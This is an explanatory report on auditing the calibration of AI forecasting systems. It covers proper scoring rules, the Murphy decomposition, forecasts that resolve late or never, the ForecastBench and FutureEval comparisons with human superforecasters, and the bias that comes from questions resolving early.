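# Auditing the calibration of AI forecasts that resolve late or never

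## Calibration, scoring and the ways a forecast can lack an outcome

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can assign probabilities to future events, such as an 80% chance that a central bank raises its rate in September or a 5% chance that a treaty collapses within the year. Several research groups have built forecasting systems on these models that search the web and use the results to estimate a probability. Anyone acting on these forecasts needs to know how far to trust them, and the usual way to find out is to wait and compare the forecasts with what happened. This is difficult when the events are years away or when nobody will ever be able to determine the outcome.

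Suppose an AI system has issued 1,000 forecasts of 80%. On the audit date, 300 of the questions have an official answer, and 240 of those answers are Yes, which matches the forecast 80%. But the other 700 questions have no answer yet, and they could pull the final frequency well away from 80%. How strongly the match supports the system's calibration depends on why the 700 answers are missing and on what a match would prove if all 1,000 questions had answers.

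### Calibration and the two common scores

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines it over a series of past forecasts, where about 80% of the events given a probability of about 80% should have happened. So a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. If a system gives an event an 80% probability and the event doesn't happen, the system may still have been right, since events given 80% should fail to happen one time in five.

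*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes forecast evaluation as a sampling problem. The ideal answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but the outcome is only a single draw from it, a Yes or a No. Telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one therefore takes many questions. Even for a perfectly calibrated system, the share of Yes answers will typically differ from 80% by about 13 percentage points among ten independent forecasts of 80%, and by about 4 points among a hundred.

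Most systems spread their forecasts over the whole scale, so auditors group them into bins (70% to 80%, say) and compare each bin's average forecast with its share of Yes answers. The choice of bins can greatly change the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and got three drastically different plots. They propose a procedure that finds the bins from the data, assuming that the share of Yes answers never falls as the forecast rises. An auditor who prefers to set the bins by hand should at least choose them before seeing any outcomes.

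Scores attach to single forecasts, and an auditor then averages them. The most common one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried about forecasters "playing the system": writing down something other than what they believed because it scored better. The Brier score in its present form is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 after a Yes and 0.64 after a No. (Brier himself summed the squares over both possible answers, so his figures are twice today's.)

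Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. With a true chance of 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, while 100% scores 0.20 and 50% scores 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper because it counts forecasts of 51% and 99% the same.

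The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.22 after a Yes and 1.61 after a No. (Some papers drop the minus sign, and then higher is better.) It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme forecasts. If an event forecast at 99% doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic score is 4.6 and would be infinite if the forecast had been 100%.

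### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score mixes up several things that an auditor would like to see separately. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to pull them apart. For each bin k, let p<sub>k</sub> be the forecast, q<sub>k</sub> the share of its events that happened and w<sub>k</sub> the bin's share of all forecasts. Let q̄ be the share of Yes answers overall. Then:

Brier score = Σ w<sub>k</sub>(p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)² − Σ w<sub>k</sub>(q<sub>k</sub> − q̄)² + q̄(1 − q̄)

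From left to right, the terms are calibration error, discrimination and the base-rate term. Calibration error measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies in their bins. Discrimination measures how far those frequencies are from the overall rate, and so how well the forecaster has separated events that happen from events that do not. The base-rate term depends only on the questions.

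*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation line by line. Within a bin, the average score is (p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)² + q<sub>k</sub>(1 − q<sub>k</sub>), by the same algebra that shows the score is proper. Averaging the second term over all bins gives q̄(1 − q̄) minus the variance of the bins' frequencies around q̄.

Murphy called discrimination "resolution", and much of the literature still does. Forecasting platforms use the same word for the official determination of a question's answer, and from here on this report uses it only in that sense.

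Suppose a system answers twenty questions. It gives 90% to ten of them, of which seven happen, and 20% to the other ten, of which three happen. The forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by 0.2 in the first bin and 0.1 in the second, so the calibration error is the average of 0.04 and 0.01, or 0.025. Half of the twenty events happened, and each bin's frequency differs from that overall rate by 0.2, so discrimination is 0.04. The base-rate term is 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.235, which matches the result of scoring the twenty forecasts one by one. The calibration error would have been zero if the system had given 70% and 30%, or if it had given 50% to every question, but the Brier score would have been 0.21 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

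According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecaster's discrimination should at least exceed its calibration error. Murphy's formula is exact only when all the forecasts in a bin are identical. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this limitation by comparing the score of the original forecasts with that of a recalibrated set. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the decomposition from the Brier score to strictly proper scores in general.

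### Calibration without skill

A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about the events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more vivid example, in which forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 becomes pope, but the forecasts are nearly useless for predicting which one. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners (20%) becomes pope and none of the other 95 do.

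Working the example through Murphy's formula shows what the calibration figure leaves out:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The better-informed forecaster gains almost four times as much in discrimination as it loses in calibration. The logarithmic score ranks the two forecasters in the same order, at 0.032 against 0.056. The calibration loss is partly an artefact, because the 10% bin held five names and only one person could become pope, so the observed frequency could only have been 0% or 20%.

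The auditor's record has the same weakness. The 1,000 forecasts are all 80%, so on their own they have no discrimination, however the remaining 700 turn out. If they are one bin of a larger record, the auditor also needs the other bins to measure discrimination.

Current AI systems fall short in much this way. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models released between June and September 2026 on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people trade contracts on events and the price can serve as a probability. The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its discrimination. On the last forecast before each event, that average had a Brier score of 0.219, against 0.176 for the market and 0.25 for a constant 50%. An auditor who checked calibration only on the average would have missed how poorly calibrated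 the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 5, was. Of the events to which it gave about 5%, 38% happened.

Because of the base-rate term, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, and within a mixed set the near toss-ups dominate the score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the toss-ups scores 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but lowers the average score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.10.

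### Why an outcome may be missing

These calculations all require outcomes. A forecast can lack an outcome for different reasons, and an auditor who labels all such forecasts "pending" will overestimate how much evidence is still to come.

The simplest reason a forecast lacks an outcome is that the resolution date set when the question was asked has not arrived. A question about the value of an index on 1 January 2040, for example, will have its answer in 2040. Sometimes the date passes and the answer is late, which also only delays an audit. Tao and colleagues picked 150 questions due to close within two weeks, and five were still unresolved when they wrote up the results. They resolved another one themselves from the official result because its platform had not done so a week after the event.

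Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks for conditional forecasts in pairs, one giving the probability of an event if a condition comes true and the other giving its probability if the condition does not. Once the condition settles, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the branch that did not occur and never scores it. For example, if it rains today, nobody can check a forecast of what would follow a dry day. At most half of the forecasts in such pairs can therefore be scored, and an auditor cannot tell which forecast in a pair will be annulled until the condition settles.

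Ambiguous wording can also leave a forecast without an outcome. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline came near, nobody was sure what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and an arbiter had to make the question more precise. An arbiter can allow such a question to resolve late rather than never, but the outcome then depends on a judgement that the forecaster could not have foreseen.

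Forecasts that lack an outcome often go unscored. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. It scores neither kind. Metaculus' *Before 2024, will Iran possess enough fissile material to make a warhead?* drew 118 forecasters and ended Annulled. Bosse and colleagues give the platform's historical annulment rate as about 8%. For the 1,499 questions their own AI system wrote, they estimate about 4%, based on three bad questions in a hand-checked sample of 100. A US government shutdown had halted the data series needed for one of the three, and the sources for the other two did not publish the required figures. Their automated resolver caught only one of the bad questions and resolved the remaining two questions as Yes or No, so a record can contain outcomes that ought to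 be missing. A forecast on an annulled question can't be checked for calibration, and the questions that remain are a biased sample if some kinds of question fail more often than others.

Some claims have no observable outcome even in principle, so waiting cannot resolve them. "There is a 70% chance that the ceasefire would have collapsed without the monitors" is about a world in which the monitors were not deployed. Causal claims have the same problem, because an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. A pair of conditional forecasts does not solve it. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance of recession if the central bank raises rates and 20% if it does not. If the bank raises rates, the 30% forecast can be scored, but the ten-point difference cannot. Some of that difference may also reflect what a rate rise reveals about the economy rather than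 what it causes. Randomised experiments can measure average effects over many cases, but they cannot show what would have happened to one particular ceasefire without monitors.

The last kind of outcome would leave no one to score the forecast. If a system gives a 5% chance of human extinction before 2100, the only answer anyone could record is No. Every score an auditor could compute on such questions therefore uses 0 for the outcome, and a forecast of 0% always scores best. The scoring rule no longer guarantees that an honest forecast has the best expected score, because that guarantee depends on averaging over both answers. Survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, since humanity would survive 95% of the time if the true chance of extinction were 5%, and 80% of the time if it were 20%.

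The 700 open forecasts will therefore provide more evidence only where the resolution date is still ahead, the forecast's condition comes true, or an arbiter is willing to decide the outcome.

### What the record must hold

Nobody can do that sorting afterwards from the probabilities alone. For each forecast, the record must include from the start the probability, the exact wording of the question, a timestamp, the model version, the scheduled resolution date and the source that will supply the answer. It must also cover every forecast the system made, including those that nobody later chooses to report.

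Metaculus likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract and tells question writers to state the date or period in the text itself. Naming the source lets a second person check the answer, which matters because resolvers make mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimate that their automated resolver is wrong about 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues show that when answers are wrong at a steady rate, forecasters scored with the logarithmic rule can expect a better score from moving extreme probabilities towards the middle than from reporting them honestly.

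A forecast may need two time stamps, one for when its research was gathered and one for when the model made the forecast. Bosse and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro forecast from web research that GPT-5 had gathered in October 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro came out, and gave the research date in the prompt as the current date. This design is sensible for comparing models, but a record with only one of the two dates would mislead an auditor about what the system could have known.

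"Model version" also has to cover more than the model, including the search service it uses. When Tao and colleagues kept Gemini 3.8 Flash and switched only the search service, its Brier score changed by up to 0.043, compared with a difference of 0.027 among the four models they tested on the same evidence. They store each search result with its source, query and retrieval time, and mark a late collection as missed instead of reconstructing it.

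Completeness is the hardest requirement to enforce, since an operator with a thousand forecasts can publish only the best hundred. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) requires each AI agent to post a hash on a public blockchain before the deadline. The hash is a short code computed from the agent's forecasts and a secret string. After the deadline, the agent discloses the forecasts and the string, and a program checks that they reproduce the code. The agent cannot alter a forecast after posting the hash, and anyone can see its history. But any blockchain address may take part, so an operator could enter under twenty addresses and advertise only the luckiest. An auditor would therefore have to ask how many addresses the operator used.

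An audit should also record failed attempts to forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares two models only on markets where both gave a usable forecast, on the grounds that unreadable answers do not occur at random. Filling the gaps with zero, 50% or the model's own average would bias the comparison, in a different direction in each case.

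## Live benchmarks that ask before the answer exists

In a live benchmark, someone other than the operator poses the questions, records every entrant's forecasts before a deadline and scores them as the answers come in. No model can have seen the answers in training, because nobody has them when the forecasts are due. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench and says it is the only such benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

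### How ForecastBench runs

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. Every night, software adds questions from nine sources to a bank. Four are platforms where people forecast or trade: Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five supply data series, such as share prices, US economic statistics and ACLED's counts of conflicts and protests. The software copies existing questions from the platforms, favouring heavily traded ones. It creates questions from the data series by filling in templates, for instance whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. A language model then removes badly written questions. The bank held 6,435 questions when the paper came out.

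Every second Sunday, FRI releases 1,000 questions, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer them before the forecast due date, which makes answering by hand impractical. When FRI also surveys people, it gives them 200 of the questions and more time, but their forecasts count as of the same due date, so both groups can draw on the same news. Half of the 1,000 questions, given only to models, pair two events and require a probability for each of the four combinations of outcomes.

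For each question from a platform, a model gives one forecast, the probability that the question will resolve Yes. For each question from a data series, it gives eight, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years after the due date. For a pair of data questions, it gives 32. Each model therefore makes thousands of forecasts in one round, but eight forecasts about the same share price are far from independent, and an auditor who treats them as independent will overestimate the precision of a calibration estimate.

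Scoring runs every night too. A data forecast gets its Brier score when its horizon arrives, though the score can change if the data provider revises the figures. A market forecast gets its final score when the platform resolves the question. Until then, the software scores it by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the previous day, which stands in for the outcome. The overall score is the average of the mean data score and the mean market score. The 2024 comparison with people had 422 data forecasts and 76 market forecasts, so each market forecast counted more than five times as much as each data forecast.

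If a model skips a question, the software enters the crowd forecast from the due date for market questions and 50% for data questions. Karger and colleagues concede that the market rule may look too generous, but they did not want entrants to gain an advantage just by scraping the market websites. They report that the top models answer every question, so the rule has little effect on the top of the ranking. An auditor measuring calibration should still remove the filled-in forecasts, since the model never made them.

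New entrants first appear on a preliminary leaderboard, once at least 225 of their data questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. They join the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. After ten days, only the 7-day forecasts have fallen due. After 50 days, the scores also include the 30-day forecasts and the market questions. So when a system first appears on the main leaderboard, none of its scored data forecasts had a horizon longer than 30 days.

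### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and today's AI systems answer questions written since then. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, so FRI adjusts them for difficulty.

Suppose a single reference model answers both sets of questions, scoring 0.15 on those from 2024 and 0.11 on those from 2026. This suggests that the later set is easier by 0.04. The superforecasters scored 0.10 on the first set, and a new AI system scores 0.08 on the second. The new system has the better (lower) raw score. But the superforecasters beat the reference model by 0.05 and the new system beats it by only 0.03, so the superforecasters are ahead after adjustment.

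This works only if the reference model's forecasting ability was the same both times. A model whose training data stop in 2023 probably knows less about the world of 2026 than about that of 2024. If so, its later score is worse partly because its knowledge is out of date, which makes the later questions look harder than they are and gives the new system too much credit for beating it. Search tools reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. A more elaborate adjustment can average over many models, but it still needs an assumption about how their abilities change over time.

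The superforecasters' score is also uncertain. Their overall Brier score in the 2024 paper was 0.096, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.076 to 0.116. New AI forecasts cannot narrow that interval. If the superforecasters were lucky or unlucky in the 2024 round, that luck affects every later comparison with them.

### From a clear human lead to a disputed tie

In the first round, 39 superforecasters each answered 20 randomly chosen questions over nine days, and some answered more. About eight superforecasters answered each question on average, and Karger and colleagues scored the median of their forecasts. They did the same for 500 members of the public. The superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Claude's prompt included the crowd forecasts for the market questions. The best score for a model without those forecasts was 0.136. The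 superforecasters' lead over the best model was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

By April 2026 the gap between superforecasters and the best AI system had shrunk but not closed. On market questions the superforecasters scored 80.3 and the best AI system 75.8 on the "Brier Index", which FRI had adopted by then. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 on this index, and a perfect one gets 100. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so the two scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. The superforecasters also led on data questions and overall. These figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the human lead because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, but it took the numbers from FRI's public leaderboard.

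In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary board, which covers only data questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

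"Indistinguishable" here is based on a test of how often chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. That probability was 41% for Cassi (p = 0.41), 16% and 15% for two submissions from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is small enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, since a test with too little data would also miss a real difference. "Likely parity" is a fair reading of Cassi's result, but with values near 0.15, superforecasters could easily be more accurate than the other three submissions. Cassi's top position in a large field is also probably due in part to luck.

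FRI cautions that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that extrapolating from them grows less reliable over time. It adds that the results may shift as more questions resolve and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. The data therefore fit parity between humans and AI better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment replied the same month in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had already conceded, was that the AI systems keep improving while the human score is a snapshot from July 2024. Good Judgment had also warned in April about early rankings. In March, four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, but by mid-April three of them had fallen below as more questions resolved. That is roughly what one would expect from a board that admits entrants after 225 results from 7-day forecasts.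 FRI says its stability analysis found early results robust, but that is hard to reconcile with three reversals out of four within weeks. Still, four closely related models from one company are a small sample, and their scores probably rose and fell together.

Another complaint, from Good Judgment, is that the superforecasters had too many questions and too little time, and did not work in teams, which usually improve their accuracy. This is only partly right, because according to Karger and colleagues, participants could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question from about halfway through the nine days. But each question had only eight forecasters, while Good Judgment says even its most basic commissions use 16 or more, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The 2024 score is therefore probably not the best that superforecasters can do, and a model that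 matches it would not necessarily match a paid team.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test much judgement. FRI had given them extra weight in its argument because they often concern novel, one-off events, whereas forecasters can do well on data questions by looking up figures and base rates. But FRI's examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A good statistical model could do well on both. Because the platforms publish their crowd forecasts, a high market score may also come more from copying those forecasts than from forecasting independently.

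FRI announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the extrapolation with a direct comparison. It does not appear to have published results from that round yet.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus has human forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so comparing them requires no adjustment for difficulty. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a benchmark with three parts: a leaderboard of major models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own bots, and human baselines. The most important baseline here is a group of Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records on the platform.

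In each of these comparisons, a team of ten Pros faces a team of the ten best bots, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their performance on questions the Pros do not answer, so lucky forecasts that helped a bot qualify do not inflate its team's score in the comparison. ForecastBench's ranking lacks this precaution. On a yes-or-no question, the team forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

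The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's. In other words, it is 100 times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores. Zero means a tie and a negative number means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the series so far:

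| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 is a substantial gap. If the Pros give 60% to an outcome that then happens, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, while −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

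The bots made no visible progress over the first four seasons and then nearly caught up with the Pros. When Metaculus (2026) launched the benchmark under its present name in February, it projected that AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027. Wilson (2026) reported the spring result in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Good Judgment's July article had cited Metaculus as saying that Pros led in every tournament "by a large margin". That was true of the results available then but no longer holds.

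The summer average of −0.26 is imprecise. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a Pro lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6. The change from spring to summer is not significant either (p = 0.784), but the jump from −20 to nearly zero is far too large to be noise of this size.

The humans did better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the bot team's score against the Pros fell to −12.08.

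ForecastBench's main weakness is that its human score is two years old. FutureEval avoids this problem and still finds a near-tie between AI and human forecasters, which makes FRI's claim of parity more believable for questions that resolve within a few months.

The most publicised AI success is weaker evidence. On 5 September 2026, an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to anyone. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Jeffrey Liang built the winner alone, in what he estimates was under 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Points also went to whoever stayed closest to the truth for longest, which rewards frequent updating and so favours bots, which can update all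 day and night.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such tournament results "more like exhibition results" than those of strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so this caution runs against his own interest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further, claiming that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. ForecastBench and FutureEval provide decent support for the claim that they equal the best humans, but the claim that they beat them rests mainly on the Cup.

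### A tie in accuracy says little about calibration

All these results compare overall accuracy, but two forecasters with the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Suppose 40% of the questions in a set resolve Yes, so the base-rate term of the Brier score is 0.24. A perfectly calibrated system with a discrimination of 0.14 scores 0.10. A system with a discrimination of 0.17 and a calibration error of 0.03 also scores 0.10, although its stated probabilities are typically about 17 percentage points away from the observed frequencies. The two would tie on a leaderboard, but a user who takes an 80% forecast at face value would do much worse with the second system.

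A good Brier score limits the calibration error, because the rest of the score cannot be negative, but the limit is loose. A score of 0.059, roughly that of the best AI system on market questions in April, would still allow a typical gap of up to 24 percentage points between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.

Neither FRI's July announcement nor the main findings of the Summer 2026 FutureEval analysis include calibration curves, which plot observed frequencies against stated probabilities, for the leading systems. Metaculus says that FutureEval's scoring evaluates calibration and discrimination as well as accuracy, but the published head-to-head score combines them in one number. Tao and colleagues still provide the clearest recent evidence on calibration, but they tested general-purpose models rather than the specialised systems at the top of these leaderboards. Telling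 the Future mentions that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning but gives no measurement.

An outside auditor could fill part of this gap. Karger and colleagues set up ForecastBench to publish its questions, resolutions and the models' forecasts as growing datasets. The auditor would first remove the filled-in forecasts and every market question that still has a crowd forecast in place of an outcome. The auditor would then draw a separate calibration curve for each horizon, because a system can be well calibrated a week ahead and overconfident six months ahead, and a pooled curve would mostly reflect the horizon with the most results. The auditor also has to keep the eight forecasts on one data question together when estimating the uncertainty, for example by resampling whole questions instead of single forecasts.

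### What live tests buy and what they cost

With a live test, nobody has to trust a developer's account of what a model was trained on. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench partly because developers' stated training cutoffs can be wrong and later rounds of training may add newer facts. Neither problem affects a live question, because the outcome does not exist when the model answers. A live test also fixes the list of questions in advance, so an entrant cannot later leave out the ones it answered badly.

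Entrants can still prepare for the type of question even when its answer does not exist yet. The templates and sources behind ForecastBench's data questions are public, and Good Judgment points out that AI developers can tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. A system might then be well calibrated on next month's share prices for reasons that would not help it forecast a coup or a treaty.

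Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, while most of its own clients want a probability for each of several outcomes or for a range of values. FRI plans to add questions about ranges. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts the author spoke to thought the systems were improving but still behind the best superforecasters.

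The main drawback of these benchmarks is the wait for results. The 2024 paper could report results for only four of its eight forecast horizons, up to 180 days. The three-year forecasts made in July 2024 resolve in July 2027, and the ten-year forecasts in July 2034. Questions in FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup resolve within a season of about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he still expects human judgement to have an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

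By the time long-range answers arrive, the model that made the forecasts may be out of use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ten-year forecasts will be the first to show how well an AI system on ForecastBench forecasts a decade ahead, but the answers will arrive in 2034, when nobody will be deciding whether to rely on that model. Specialised systems are also harder to audit because their developers keep changing them. Cassi improved its research pipeline between January and July 2026, and Metaculus lets bot makers swap in newer models during a season. A long record under one name can therefore combine forecasts from several systems, and an auditor needs the version history to separate them.

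Waiting gives an auditor more outcomes for old systems, but people usually want to use recent ones. A recent system's record will contain many open forecasts and far fewer resolved ones, nearly all of them made in its first few weeks.

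## Why the forecasts that resolve first are a biased sample

The first answers in a forecasting record are a biased sample of the answers it will eventually contain. A question such as "Will X happen by 2036?" resolves Yes as soon as X happens, possibly next month, but normally can't resolve No until 2036. Before then, nearly all the questions of this kind that have resolved will have resolved Yes, however good the forecasts are.

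### How calibrated forecasts come to look too low

Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and 30% is the true chance for each. Suppose also that the hazard is constant, meaning that an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year. The chance that an event happens within t years is then 1 − 0.7<sup>t/10</sup>. That is 6.9% for two years, so about 69 of the forecasts will have resolved by then, all of them Yes.

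A bin that contains only Yes answers would make any auditor suspicious, but in practice long and short questions share a bin. Say the system also gave a correct 30% to 1,000 two-year questions on the same day. These have all resolved after two years, 300 of them Yes. The pooled record then has 369 Yes answers among 1,069, or 34.5%, and the system seems to underestimate how often things happen although every forecast was calibrated. The distortion gets worse for as long as the ten-year questions stay open:

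| Years since the forecasts | Ten-year questions resolved | Yes answers among them | Yes share in the pooled record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 69 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 163 | 163 | 39.8% |
| 9 | 275 | 275 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% |

The 700 No answers all arrive at the end of the tenth year, so a nine-year-old record misleads more than a two-year-old one.

Early answers can also hide overconfidence. Of the system's 1,000 forecasts of 80%, 300 have resolved, 240 of them Yes. That is 80%, so the system looks well calibrated. But if 100 of the Yes answers came ahead of schedule, only 140 of the 200 questions that were due resolved Yes, which is 70% and means the system is overconfident.

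Some questions have the opposite asymmetry. "Will the prime minister stay in office until 2030?" can resolve No at any time but Yes only at the end. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand and found 798 that could resolve early only as Yes and 197 that could resolve early only as No. Another 775 had a fixed date, and 235 were unclear or could go either way. The two asymmetries will partly cancel in a mixed record, but the sample has about four times as many questions that can resolve early only as Yes, so early answers on Metaculus lean towards Yes.

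Questions with a fixed date, such as who wins an election or where a share price stands on 1 June, are free of the problem because both answers arrive on the same day. ForecastBench's data questions work like this, but its market questions often don't. An auditor who removes the market questions that still have a crowd forecast in place of an outcome would therefore create the bias, unless the auditor also removes those that resolved ahead of their scheduled date. (The same asymmetry can give away answers in a backtest, since a question with a distant deadline that has already resolved is probably a Yes.)

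### The Metaculus data and the scheduled-date filter

Lehmann (2025) named the problem in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* and first showed it in a simulation. He generated 100,000 events, each with its own probability distribution over time and a randomly drawn scheduled resolution date. An imaginary forecaster knew each distribution exactly and stated the true chance that the event would happen by its scheduled date. He then audited the forecaster at ten points in time. At the first nine, events had happened more often than forecast. The forecasts matched the frequencies only at the tenth, when every scheduled date had passed.

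He also examined 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on the 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by 1 August 2024. Only 35 of the questions, or 1.7%, were scheduled to resolve after that day. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they did in August 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of Yes answers at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01).

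That is a large effect for so few questions. If each question counted once, 35 extra Yes answers among 2,018 could raise the overall frequency by at most 1.7 points. Lehmann says the shift could only have been upwards, because an event that resolves before its date must have happened. This holds for questions that can resolve early only as Yes, but not for the 197 that can resolve early only as No. The Metaculus record went back to 2015, so most of its questions had had time to fall due. The distortion could be much larger for a recent AI system with many long-range forecasts.

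Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled resolution date had passed by the audit date, excluding even resolved questions that were scheduled for later. This works because whether a question is included then depends on a date fixed in advance rather than on what happened. In the worked example, the filter removes the 69 early answers and leaves 300 Yes answers out of 1,000. Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for this bias.

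The filter works only if nobody moves the scheduled dates and someone enters the No answers once they are due. If a platform extends a deadline because the event has not happened yet, a No answer leaves the sample. Metaculus once had up to 40 overdue AI questions whose author had promised to resolve them within weeks, and 18 months later he had not done so. An auditor should look up such answers independently, because people are more likely to notice that an event has happened than that a deadline has passed without it.

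The filter's main drawback is delay. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had put the 30-year chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at under 10%. A few such surprises are to be expected across many areas, so this one doesn't show that the forecasts failed, and the filter would postpone any verdict until 2038. Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk in the meantime. A 10% chance over 30 years would then be about a 4% chance over the first 11 years, and an auditor could compare such figures for all areas with the earthquakes so far. Lehmann would have preferred the survey to publish a probability for each year, which would have made the assumption unnecessary.

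### Sorting questions by how long the answer took

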